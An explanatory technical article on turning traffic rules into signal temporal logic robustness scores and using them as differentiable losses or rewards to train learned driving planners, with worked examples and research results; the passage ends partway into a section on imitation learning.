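# Training learned driving planners with temporal-logic rule losses and rewards

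## How does a traffic rule become a number that can train a planner?

A learned planner is a neural network that computes how a car should move next. Its input describes the lanes, the signs and lights, the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and the state of the car it drives, called the ego vehicle. Its output is either a trajectory, which is a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, or a control command, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Engineers do not write the traffic code into the network. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, see this as the main reason automated cars break traffic law. They argue that most models learn behaviour implicitly from data, and that their training includes no equivalent of the knowledge exam human drivers must pass. One of their examples is a robotaxi that stopped inside an intersection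 and caused long queues.

Researchers have tried to close this gap by writing traffic rules in a formal logic, computing from the logic how well a trajectory satisfies each rule, and using the resulting number in training. In imitation learning, the network sees recorded scenes along with what an expert driver did, and training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which measures how far its output is from the recording. A rule can add a penalty to this loss. In reinforcement learning, there is no expert to copy. The network, called a policy, tries actions, usually in simulation, and training strengthens the actions that earn more reward over time. A rule can supply that reward. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this trial and error with supervised learning, which depends on large labelled datasets. A reward only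 has to be computable, whereas a loss has to be differentiable so that training can work out which small change to the trajectory would lower it.

There are also two ways to test a planner. Open-loop evaluation gives the planner recorded scenes and scores each plan against the recorded data. The car never carries out the plan, so a mistake at one moment cannot put it in a worse position at the next. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator executes the plan, and the planner continues from wherever its actions have taken the car. A rule score can measure the plans in an open-loop test or the simulated driving in a closed-loop test.

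### Signal temporal logic and its score

Most traffic rules involve time. A driver must stop before entering the junction, restore a gap within a few seconds, or wait until the light changes. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for expressing such rules in terms of measured quantities. Its smallest unit is the predicate, a true-or-false condition that compares a quantity with a threshold, such as "speed is at most 50 km/h". "And", "or", "not" and "implies" build larger formulas from predicates. Temporal operators specify when a formula must hold. "Always" means at every moment of a time interval, and "eventually" means at some moment of it. "Until" requires one formula to hold from now until a second becomes true, at some time within the interval (*On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, 2013).

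Temporal logic also has operators for the past. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use them to express the rule that a car passing the stop line at a stop sign must already have stood still continuously for a set time with the line ahead of it. They also note that nearly all formalised traffic rules begin with "always" because a rule has to hold at all times, and the formula inside the "always" specifies the situations in which it applies.

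A formula of this sort is either true or false. STL also assigns it a signed number, the robustness, usually written ρ. The robustness of a predicate is its signed distance to the threshold, and each operator combines the robustness values of its parts. The definitions below follow Lin and colleagues and *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020).

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
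|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ implies ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ, from a to b | the lowest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b | the highest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| φ until ψ, from a to b | for each moment between t + a and t + b, the smaller of ρ(ψ) at that moment and the lowest ρ(φ) since t; then the highest of these values |

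The line for "implies" follows from its definition, since "φ implies ψ" is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ". For the temporal lines, *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as a chain of "and" over time, which gives a minimum, and "eventually" as a chain of "or", which gives a maximum.

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) states that a formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if its robustness is negative, a property called soundness. A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether the formula is true.

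### From statute to formula

Under Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), the gap to the vehicle ahead must, as a rule, be large enough that a driver can stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. The section doesn't specify a distance in metres, a reaction time or a braking strength. The German accident insurer BGN calls the wording rather unspecific.

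In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this duty and others for German motorways into formulas in four steps. They collected the relevant passages from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and legal commentary. They then restated each rule in precise natural language, which lawyers can still check, extracted reusable predicates and functions from it, and combined these into a temporal-logic formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) similarly separates codification, which sets a rule's logical form, from concretisation, which defines its predicates. It also splits each rule into a premise and a conclusion, with exceptions in the premise.

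The safe-distance rule, which Maierhofer and colleagues label R_G1, has that shape:

always ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬ once in the last 3 s ( cut-in ∧ previously ¬ cut-in ) ⇒ safe distance )

The symbol ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "implies". Two cars are in the same lane if the sets of lanes they occupy overlap. Another car is in front of the ego vehicle if its rear bumper is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front bumper. The other car cuts in when it straddles more than one lane, overlaps the ego vehicle's lane, and is angled towards it.

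The middle part is the exception. A driver who has kept a proper gap can lose it through no fault of their own when another vehicle cuts in, so the rule gives the ego vehicle 3 seconds to restore the distance. The nested "previously not" identifies the first moment of the cut-in, so the 3 seconds start then and a slow lane change does not extend them. While the exception applies, the premise is false, so the whole implication is true whatever the gap.

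The conclusion holds the physics. Let v be the ego vehicle's speed and w the speed of the car in front, a and b the strongest braking of each, and t the ego vehicle's reaction time. Then:

required gap = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·t

The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance, the second is that of the car in front, and the third is the distance the ego vehicle travels before its brakes act. The predicate is true if the actual gap exceeds the required one. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car in front can brake harder than the ego vehicle. The assumption is needed because the formula compares only the two stopping points. If the ego vehicle had the stronger brakes, the cars could collide before stopping even if the ego vehicle's calculated stopping point was behind the other car's.

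Maierhofer and colleagues wrote their formulas in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and built them on true-or-false propositions, so their checks show only whether a rule is satisfied. Converting the formulas to STL is easy because, according to Lin and colleagues, the only difference is that each basic proposition must become a predicate based on a number. For the safe distance, that number is already available as the actual gap minus the required gap.

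### The rule in numbers

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a car doing 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 s. The ego vehicle needs 56.25 m to brake to a halt, the car in front needs 39.06 m, and the ego vehicle travels 9 m during the reaction time. The required gap is 56.25 − 39.06 + 9, or about 26.2 m. A gap of 30 m therefore scores +3.8, and a gap of 24 m scores −2.2.

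A trajectory yields one such score per time step. In the table below, the ego vehicle starts with the 30 m gap, holds its speed for one second, and then brakes gently at 2 m/s² while the car in front keeps going at 25 m/s.

| Time (s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30 | 30.00 | 26.19 | +3.81 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 27.50 | 26.19 | +1.31 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 25.00 | 26.19 | −1.19 |
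| 1.5 | 29 | 22.75 | 22.20 | +0.55 |
| 2.0 | 28 | 21.00 | 18.34 | +2.66 |

"Always keep the safe distance" takes the lowest of these scores, so the trajectory scores −1.19 and counts as a violation. Averaging the column would give about +1.4 and hide the violation. "Eventually keep the safe distance" would take the highest score, +3.81. The score has recovered by the last row, even though the gap is smallest there, because slowing down shortens the ego vehicle's stopping distance faster than the gap closes.

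The example keeps the premise of the rule fixed: same lane, car in front, no recent cut-in. In the full formula, the premise has a score too, and "implies" takes the larger of the negated premise score and the conclusion's score. Suppose lateral overlap measures "same lane", and the two cars overlap by 1.8 m. With a 24 m gap, the formula then scores −1.8 instead of −2.2, because moving 1.8 m sideways out of the lane is a smaller change, on this measure, than dropping back 2.2 m. Either change would satisfy the rule, and the logic includes no preference between them.

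Comparing sideways distance with following distance is already questionable, and other predicates in the rule set involve speeds or angles. Definitions of robustness say how to combine predicate scores but leave the engineer to choose those scores. Lin and colleagues use simulation to put all predicates on one scale. They sample many possible futures for the ego vehicle and calculate the share in which the predicate holds. If the predicate is true now, that share is its score; if it is false now, the score is minus the share in which it fails. They then train a regression model to estimate these scores, because the sampling is too slow to run on the road. The scores have no units and account for what the car can physically do, but they are no longer distances that can be measured directly.

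### Why training needs the graded score

A true-or-false verdict classes a 24 m gap and a 5 m gap as the same, but their robustness scores are −2.2 and −21.2. The score also shows how to improve. One more metre of gap adds 1 to it, and driving 1 m/s slower at this speed adds about 4, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If a small adjustment to the network widens the gap from 24.0 to 24.1 m, the verdict stays "false" and training gets no signal that the adjustment helped. Reinforcement learning can work with only a verdict, but then a slight violation and a gross one receive the same reward.

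Huang and colleagues, who adopted R_G1 in STL form and used its robustness as a reward, also argue that a binary label cannot properly capture a duty that depends on context, such as not impeding the traffic flow. A binary label also leaves no room for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to get around an obstacle. Manas, Keser and Knoll's survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), likewise recommends the margin for vague duties like keeping a "sufficient" distance.

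The score is exact for a given formula, but the law is vague, so somebody has to choose the constants that set the threshold. Maierhofer and colleagues used 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle's braking and 10.5 m/s² for the other car's. With those values, the required gap in the example falls to 24.2 m, and the 24 m gap scores −0.2 instead of −2.2.

The minimum in "always" also makes training harder because improving any moment except the worst leaves the score unchanged. The usual remedy is smooth robustness, which replaces minimum and maximum with differentiable approximations.

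### What the formula leaves out

German courts use following distances that differ from the formula's. According to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal practice guide, the working rule is half the speedometer reading in metres, or 54 m at 108 km/h. On fast roads, the gap must always be at least the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, here 45 m. Fines begin when the gap falls below half the distance given by the first rule, here 27 m. The 30 m gap that scored +3.8 would therefore not incur a fine, but it is too short under both of the courts' rules of thumb.

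With both cars at 108 km/h, the difference is larger. The speed terms nearly cancel, and the required gap under Maierhofer and colleagues' constants is about 11 m. A human driver who held that gap for any length of time would face a one-month driving ban. The formula allows it because it uses a machine's reaction time, 0.3 seconds. This may well be a fair reading of section 4(1), which is meant to ensure that the car behind can stop in time. But a positive score shows compliance with only one interpretation of the duty, and other drivers and the police may be using another.

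Exceptions are harder to translate into a formula than thresholds. The statute requires a safe gap "as a rule", while the formula requires it "always", with a single exemption. Courts excuse a temporary shortfall caused by another car changing lanes or by the car in front braking suddenly, but R_G1 exempts only the lane change. If an ego vehicle at 30 m/s is keeping exactly the required gap when the car ahead brakes at full force, its score drops to −9 by the end of the 0.3 s reaction time, because it has used up the 9 m allowance for reacting and the formula requires a fresh one at every moment. The formula records a violation even though the car has done what section 4(1) demands and will stop without a collision. Courts also disagree on how long a shortfall must last to count as a violation, so a formula has to adopt one of their positions. Haufe reports that one higher regional court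 required at least 3 seconds or 140 m, while those in Koblenz and Oldenburg accepted a brief shortfall as enough.

These choices affect how to read the figures for human driving. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 recorded trajectories, each several seconds long, most of them from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. Only 62.92% of the vehicles satisfied the distance rule R_G1, 77.92% satisfied the speed rule, and 36.56% satisfied every rule tested. A trajectory fails if it breaks a rule for even a moment, so courts would probably not uphold some of the distance violations. But the formula requires a far shorter gap than the courts' rules of thumb, so the share of tailgaters by the courts' standard may be even higher. Either way, a planner trained only to imitate traffic like this will learn to follow too closely.

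In a project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a car manufacturer, a law firm and BTC Embedded Systems formalised 111 StVO rules for highway driving. Because the legal terms were vague, the team wrote two versions of each rule, one to detect with confidence that a driver had satisfied it and one to detect with confidence that a driver had broken it. Cases that trigger neither version remain undecided. A single robustness score has no undecided range, because its sign changes at one exact value.

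Some duties cannot be expressed as a threshold. Section 1 of the StVO demands constant caution and mutual consideration, and forbids obstructing others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. Section 11(3) requires drivers to give up their right of way when the traffic situation calls for it. To encode either rule, an engineer would have to list in advance the situations in which an otherwise lawful manoeuvre becomes unlawful. Rules that do fit a formula still have to be kept up to date. Jian and colleagues point out that legal duties vary between countries and even between cities, and that amendments take effect on set dates, which makes hand-written rule bases laborious to maintain. A planner trained on the old constants would need retraining when the law changed.

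## How does a network learn from a temporal-logic score by gradient descent?

Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A common loss based on a robustness score ρ is max(0, m − ρ), where m is a safety margin. This loss is zero when the trajectory satisfies the rule by at least m, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. Lowering it requires the derivative of ρ with respect to each weight. To find that derivative, training must account for how a change in the weight affects the planned positions and speeds, then the predicate scores, and finally the score of the whole formula.

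Software for training neural networks already handled the step from weights to outputs. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) added the step from outputs to the temporal-logic score with STLCG, a tool that converts any STL formula into the same kind of calculation as a neural network.

### From formula to gradient

STLCG starts from the formula's parse tree. For the safe-distance rule, the root is "always" and its child is "implies", which branches into the premise and the conclusion. The predicates are the leaves. Reversing the tree's arrows turns it into a computation graph. The trajectory enters at the predicates, each operator combines its inputs, and the formula's score comes out at the root. The operators need only sign changes, minimums and maximums, so their derivatives are easy to write down. The chain rule then gives the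 derivative of the score with respect to any input by multiplying the derivatives along each path from that input to the root and adding the products. PyTorch and similar libraries do this automatically through backpropagation.

In the earlier braking example, the worst moment came at 1.0 s, when the ego vehicle was doing 30 m/s and the score was −1.19. One more metre of gap would add 1 to the score, and driving 1 m/s slower would add about 4. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.01 lowers the planned speed at 1.0 s by 0.02 m/s and puts the car 0.01 m further back. The score then rises by about 0.09, so its derivative with respect to this weight is about 9, and training will raise the weight.

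When temporal operators are nested, as in "eventually, the car stays stopped for one second", the outer operator needs the inner formula's score at every possible starting moment. Each node of the graph therefore outputs a robustness trace, a list with one score per starting moment. STLCG computes the trace by working backwards from the end of the trajectory and keeping the highest or lowest score so far. If the inner scores are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, the trace for "eventually" is 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 from the last moment to the first. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the trajectory's length for "always" and "eventually", and at most with the square of the length for "until". Leung and colleagues prove that the graph returns the exact trace for every formula and every trajectory.

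A time window can also extend past the end of the plan. STLCG fills the gap by repeating the last value, which assumes that whatever held at the end of the plan still holds afterward. If the user fills it with a large negative number instead, "eventually" fails whenever its whole window lies beyond the plan. For a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead, the choice of fill value can determine whether a rule with a long window counts as satisfied.

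Leung and colleagues first used the gradient to adjust a path directly, without a network. The rule required a simulated robot to spend five time steps in each of two boxes and stay out of a circular region. The initial path was a straight line that broke the rule, and gradient descent reshaped it until it complied. If a network had produced the path, backpropagation would have carried the same gradient back to the network's weights.

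### Scoring every starting moment at once

Working backwards one step at a time is slow on graphics processors, which rely on doing many calculations in parallel. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step-by-step calculation with a mask, an idea from transformers, the networks behind large language models. The method copies the inner scores into a grid with one column for each starting moment. The mask overwrites every entry outside that moment's time window with a number too large to be the minimum or too small to be the maximum, depending on which is needed. A single operation then finds the minimum or maximum of every column at once.

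They timed both tools on six formulas and trajectories of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor, the masking method cut the median computing time by around 95% in the JAX library and 85% in PyTorch. Its running time stayed almost constant as trajectories got longer, except for "until", while STLCG's grew. The speedup is therefore probably smaller for a driving plan of a few dozen steps. The masking method also needs more memory, because its grid grows with the square of the trajectory's length, and with the cube for "until". On an ordinary processor with JAX, it took about nine times as long as STLCG on the "until" formula.

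Giving a mask soft edges also makes the score differentiable with respect to the time window's bounds. Kapoor and colleagues used this to find, from noisy data, the interval in which a signal was positive. An engineer could fit a rule's grace period to recorded driving in the same way, but the result would describe what drivers do, which may differ from what the law allows.

### Why the exact minimum gives so little to learn from

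The derivative of a minimum is 1 for the lowest input and 0 for the others. In the braking example, "always" therefore sends the entire gradient to the moment at 1.0 s. The plan gets no correction at 0.5 s, when the car still has 1.31 m to spare but is closing in quickly. Nested operators repeat this selection at every level, so most of a trajectory can have a derivative of zero. Leung and colleagues add that a score is fragile to noisy data if it depends on one point.

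How serious this problem is depends on what the network outputs. If it outputs positions, the gradient reaches only one of them. If it outputs accelerations, the gradient reaches every acceleration before 1.0 s, because the position at that time depends on all of them.

Two smooth replacements for the maximum are in common use. Log-sum-exp combines the scores x₁ to xₙ as follows:

smooth maximum = (1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

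A higher β brings the result closer to the true maximum. The alternative is a softmax-weighted average that weights each score xᵢ in proportion to e^(βxᵢ), so high scores dominate. For a smooth minimum, both methods negate the inputs and the result.

The table shows how strongly the score of "always" responds to each moment in the braking example, with β = 1.

| Time (s) | Score | Exact minimum | Log-sum-exp | Weighted average |
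|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +3.81 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | +1.31 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1.0 | −1.19 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | +0.55 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| 2.0 | +2.66 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Log-sum-exp gives every moment a positive derivative, so an improvement at any moment raises the overall score. With the weighted average, four of the five derivatives are negative. Raising the score of a moment that is already safe reduces its weight, which shifts the average towards the bad moment. For scores well above the average, this shift outweighs the direct gain from the higher score, so training slightly pushes safe moments to become less safe.

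With β = 10, almost all of the gradient goes back to the time step at 1.0 s under either formula. Lowering β spreads the gradient over more time steps but makes the score less accurate, so many engineers start training with a low β and gradually raise it.

Leung and colleagues also propose a simpler fix, a weighted sum of the scores over the window. The user can choose weights that spread the gradient as evenly as they like, but the sum no longer expresses "always", because high scores at some times can offset a violation at another, as in the braking example.

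When a tool works through time step by step, as STLCG does, the weighted average also depends on when the high score occurs. Take "eventually" over three moments, one scoring 1 and the others 0, with β = 1. Averaging all three at once gives 0.58. Averaging step by step gives 0.73 if the high score comes first and 0.49 if it comes last, because the tool averages the last moment twice. Kapoor and colleagues point out that log-sum-exp gives the same result step by step as all at once, and that masking avoids the problem with either formula.

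### When the smooth score is wrong

The error of log-sum-exp has a simple limit. Let M be the highest of n scores. The sum inside the logarithm contains the term e^(βM) and otherwise only positive terms, so it is at least e^(βM). None of its n terms is larger than e^(βM), so it is at most n·e^(βM). Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by β gives:

M ≤ smooth maximum ≤ M + log(n)/β

The smooth maximum is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log(n)/β, which happens when all n scores are equal. Similarly, the smooth minimum can only underestimate the true minimum, by at most the same amount. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states both bounds.

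The overshoot from log-sum-exp can hide a violation. Suppose a rule requires a car to stop at some point before a junction, and the formula counts any speed up to 0.1 m/s as stopped. A car creeps along at 0.2 m/s for all 20 steps of its plan. Its speed is 0.1 m/s above the threshold at every step, so the exact score of "eventually" is −0.1. With β = 10, log-sum-exp adds log(20)/10, or about 0.30, which gives a smooth score of +0.20. If the loss includes no margin, it is zero, and training does not correct the rolling stop. The smooth score turns negative only when β is above about 30.

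"Always" takes a minimum, so it errs in the other direction. A car that complies by 0.1 at every step scores −0.20, so training keeps correcting a plan that already obeys the rule. This may make the planner too cautious, but it doesn't give a violation a passing score.

Softmax-weighted averages reverse the direction of the errors. An average always lies between the lowest and highest inputs, so the smooth maximum can only be too low and the smooth minimum too high. The operator that can score a violated rule as satisfied is now "always", which takes a minimum over the time steps. The table gives the scores for 20 steps with β = 10.

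| Rule and scores | Exact | Log-sum-exp | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually: −0.1 at every step | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Eventually: +0.1 once, −0.1 otherwise | +0.10 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| Always: +0.1 at every step | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Always: −0.1 once, +0.1 otherwise | −0.10 | −0.23 | +0.04 |

Log-sum-exp can give a positive score to a trajectory that breaks a traffic rule. Nearly all formalised traffic rules begin with "always", which takes a minimum, and log-sum-exp never overestimates a minimum. But most of them continue with "implies", which takes a maximum, and log-sum-exp overestimates maximums. Suppose that at one moment the premise of a rule holds by 0.05 and the conclusion fails by 0.05, while every other moment satisfies the rule by a wide margin. The exact score is −0.05. Smoothing the "implies" adds log(2)/10, or about 0.07, so the formula scores about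 +0.02 even though the rule is broken.

Luo and colleagues prove that the smooth score never exceeds the exact score when a formula has a single smooth minimum over exact quantities. With nested operators it can, so each level adds to an error allowance. If the smooth score exceeds the total allowance, the exact rule holds. A large β keeps the allowance small. At β = 500, it is 0.006 for 25 steps. An engineer can also train on the smooth score and test on the exact one, because only training needs the derivative.

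### What a machine-checked score proves

A programming mistake in the score or its derivative would be hard to notice, because training would still run and the loss might still fall. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) guards against such mistakes with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The researchers defined STL in Isabelle's language, along with a log-sum-exp version of robustness and its derivative. They proved theorems about all three, then had Isabelle turn the definitions into code. PyTorch calls this code to compute the score and the gradient. GradSTL also accepts trajectories with irregular time steps, whereas STLCG and STLCG++ assume even ones.

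One theorem states that the derivative is correct for any positive amount of smoothing. The other states that the score is sound, but only in the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. A trajectory satisfies the formula if its limiting score is positive and violates it if that score is negative. At any fixed amount of smoothing, the sign can still be wrong. For the creeping car, with 0.2 s between steps and smoothing equivalent to β = 10, GradSTL's formula also gives about +0.20, a positive score for a violation, even though the code computes the formula correctly.

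The score can also understate how severe a violation is, because GradSTL compares predicate scores with times to decide whether a moment lies inside the time window. Under "always", this limits the magnitude of a violation's score to the time since the window opened. For example, a car that is 5 m too close 0.4 s into the window scores about −0.4 before smoothing. This is consistent with the soundness theorem, which concerns only the score's sign.

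Neither theorem is about networks. Chevallier and colleagues' example directly optimises the path of a medical robot. The robot has to fetch medicine, spend five seconds at the patient's bedside and return to its dock within 50 seconds, while keeping to a speed limit and avoiding the furniture. After 500 rounds of optimisation, the path satisfied the formula. If they had trained a planner instead, the proof would have covered the score and its gradient, but not whether training finds a compliant planner or whether a planner that complies in the training scenes also complies in new ones.

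### Predicates that differ in kind and in unit

All these tools take the predicates as given and assume that each is a differentiable function of the trajectory, but many traffic predicates are not. For example, the "same lane" predicate in the German motorway rules jumps when a wheel crosses the line, and its derivative is zero everywhere else. Overlap tests in ordinary geometry software have the same problem.

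Luo and colleagues replace such tests with smooth ones. Two convex polygons overlap only if their projections onto the perpendicular of each edge overlap, and the smallest of these overlaps measures how deeply one polygon has entered the other. Replacing each minimum and maximum with log-sum-exp makes this depth a differentiable function of the corner positions. On random pairs of polygons, the smoothed depths agreed well with values from Shapely, a standard geometry library. Less smoothing brought the values closer but made the gradient change more abruptly near contact. The researchers built the method for robot arms, but it could also apply to cars, which are convex polygons when seen from above.

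Even differentiable predicates are hard to combine if their units differ. Suppose a plan is 2.2 m too close to the car in front and 1.5 m/s too fast, and the formula joins the two rules with "and", which takes the minimum of their scores. The minimum is −2.2, so training corrects the gap. With speed in km/h, the speeding would score −5.4, and training would correct the speed instead, even though the rules are unchanged. Units also affect the smoothing, since an error of 0.30 is small for a gap in metres but large for a score that runs from −1 to 1.

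The usual fix is to divide each score by a constant so that all scores fall between −1 and 1. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2023) shows that this works badly because the constant has to be large enough for the most extreme case, such as two cars at opposite edges of a wide motorway. Everyday values therefore end up close to zero. In 1,000 randomly chosen moments of recorded German traffic, the "same lane" scores covered less than a quarter of the available range.

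Their alternative, model predictive robustness, introduced the idea described earlier: scoring a predicate by the share of possible futures in which it keeps its current truth value. They sampled 1,000 manoeuvres for the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 s, took the other cars' movements from the recordings, and rescaled the shares to between −1 and 1. Scores for "same lane" then covered almost the whole range. The score also depends on speed. A car drifting towards the lane marking scores lower than one driving parallel to it at the same distance, although a score based on position alone would rate them equally.

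Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a smooth curve through known examples, instead of sampling on the road. It predicts each score in about 4 ms and is differentiable, so it could be used to train networks. It would probably work less well for gross violations. If no manoeuvre can restore a safe gap within 1.5 s, the score is near its minimum whether the gap is 5 m or 10 m, so the gradient is close to zero.

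Lin and colleagues tested the score in a conventional planner, which generates hundreds of candidate trajectories and picks the top-ranked one. Across 100 motorway scenarios, 88% of the plans chosen with the new score scored better than the human driver's trajectory, compared with 54% for the old score. But each planner was evaluated with its own score, so part of the difference may come from the change in scoring rather than from better plans. The experiment did not train a network. A new set of rules may also need a new prediction model and new inputs.

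### Training through a known vehicle model

The gradient of a rule score can also steer a network that is already trained. Kapoor and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory over many small steps. They used the gradient to nudge each step towards compliance with the rule. Only 52% of the trajectories satisfied one test formula, and 63% satisfied the other. The steering also has to be repeated for every new trajectory.

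Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, do this during training instead. Their network receives the current state and outputs control commands for the next 10 to 25 time steps. A known model of the vehicle converts the commands into a trajectory, and the smooth robustness of this trajectory gives the loss, with a margin of 0.5 and β = 500. Because the vehicle model is differentiable, the gradient passes from the score back through the trajectory and the commands to the network's weights. The method needs no expert recordings, only starting situations, and Meng and Fan sampled 50,000 of these.

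One of Meng and Fan's six tasks is driving at junctions. The network controls only acceleration, since the route and the steering are given. The rules require the car to avoid hitting the car in front, to wait at red lights, and to stop for one second at a stop sign before entering the junction, unless a signal requires it to yield for longer. The car's current position and speed do not show how long it has already waited, so Meng and Fan add a timer to the state, and the formula requires the timer to pass one second.

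As written, though, the formula's timer runs whenever the car is within one unit of distance of the junction, even if it is moving. A car that takes more than a second to creep through this zone therefore satisfies the formula without stopping. Both manoeuvres get a positive score, so gradient descent does not favour the full stop.

In testing, 20 cars drove through 20 junctions, and Meng and Fan counted the share of short stretches of driving that satisfied the formula. They also varied the settings and measured compliance on validation data:

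| Setting changed | Value | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness β | 1 | 54.2% |
| | 10 | 94.6% |
| | 100 | 95.7% |
| | 10,000 | 95.6% |
| Margin m | 0 | 78.8% |
| | 0.1 | 91.2% |
| | 0.5 | 95.7% |

The error bound may explain the poor result at β = 1. At that setting, log-sum-exp can overshoot by 2.3 to 3.2 for 10 to 25 steps, several times the margin of 0.5, so the network could get a perfect score for "eventually" without ever satisfying the rule. More surprisingly, compliance did not suffer at β = 10,000, where the minimum is almost exact and nearly all of the gradient goes to one moment. Here the network outputs accelerations, so the gradient at one moment reaches all the commands before it, and the worst moment differs from one training situation to the next. On this task at least, an inaccurate score did far more damage than a concentrated gradient. A network that outputs positions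 directly might depend more on smoothing.

Without a margin, training stops correcting a plan as soon as it barely complies with the rule, so a small error in a new situation is enough to cause a violation.

On the junction task, the method did no better than the best reinforcement-learning baseline, although it trained in about half the time. It had an advantage on tasks with more complicated rules, such as a robot that must visit destinations and recharge before its battery runs out. Meng and Fan acknowledge that the loss cannot guarantee compliance, so they add a backup that searches for another plan at run time whenever the network's plan breaks the formula. They tested the backup on a simulated ship by moving one obstacle off the centreline, where the training obstacles had been, and enlarging another. The ship stayed safe in 6% of cases with the network alone and in all cases with the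 backup.

### Training through a differentiable simulator

A few equations can describe a car's acceleration, but not a robot whose feet strike the ground or a vehicle that slides. For these, a differentiable simulator computes the physics so that backpropagation can pass through it. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) combined such a simulator with linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that uses true-or-false statements and has no numerical time limits. They prefer linear temporal logic to STL because an STL score usually depends on the whole history of a trajectory, while standard reinforcement-learning methods expect a reward that depends only on the current state. Linear temporal logic provides the missing memory through an automaton, a small diagram of stages that records how much of the task the system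 has completed. Meng and Fan's timer does a similar job for a single rule.

The automaton jumps from stage to stage, so it has no useful derivative. Bozkurt and colleagues replace each true-or-false statement with a probability. For example, the statement that a quantity is above its threshold counts as true with probability 0.73 if the quantity is 1 above the threshold, and 0.99 if it is 5 above. The automaton then has a probability of being in each stage, and the reward grows with the probability of being in a stage that counts as success. These probabilities depend on the choice of units. A car 1 m inside a zone counts as inside with probability 0.73 if distance is in metres, but barely above 0.5 if it is in kilometres.

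In an example of the method, a car brakes from 10 m/s and has to stop in a parking area 10 to 20 m ahead, without touching the grass beyond it. Any constant braking between 2.5 and 5 m/s² succeeds. With true-or-false statements, the estimated reward changes abruptly at these two limits and slopes only slightly elsewhere. Softening the statements turns the jumps into slopes that gradient descent can follow. Far from the limits the slopes remain shallow, so a noisy estimate of the gradient can still lead training the wrong way. The simulator helps by supplying a more precise estimate.

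In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart and of three robots with legs, the methods that used the simulator's gradient learned faster and earned up to twice the reward of standard reinforcement learning. On the cart, they reached an estimated success probability above 0.8 within 20 million steps, while one standard method had learned nothing useful after 100 million. When Bozkurt and colleagues used the original rewards, which have jumps, the gradient-based methods mostly did worse than the standard ones. The standard methods did not benefit from the softened reward, so the improvement came from being able to differentiate the reward, not just from its finer grading. None of the tasks involved traffic.

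Both ways of training through a model work less well over long drives. Backpropagation multiplies one set of derivatives per time step, so a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 11 over 25 steps and to about 5 × 10²⁰ over 500. Factors below 1 shrink the product towards zero just as quickly. The methods chosen by Bozkurt and colleagues cut a long drive into short segments and use a second network to estimate the value of everything after each segment. Meng and Fan's planner avoids the problem by looking at most a few seconds ahead. In either case, the accuracy of the gradient depends on the accuracy of the model, including its assumptions about what the other cars will do.

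## What happens when traffic rules are added to imitation learning?

A planner trained only to copy human drivers also learns their violations, because imitation learning treats everything in the recordings as correct driving. One example is the short following distances in the German motorway recordings. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) also found speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives with a simulator for testing planners.

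The recordings also rarely include collisions or cars leaving the road, so the network gets few examples of what to avoid. Shah, DeCastro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* that closed-loop driving makes this worse. A small early error puts the car in a position that no recorded driver was in, where the network's next output is less accurate, and the errors build up.

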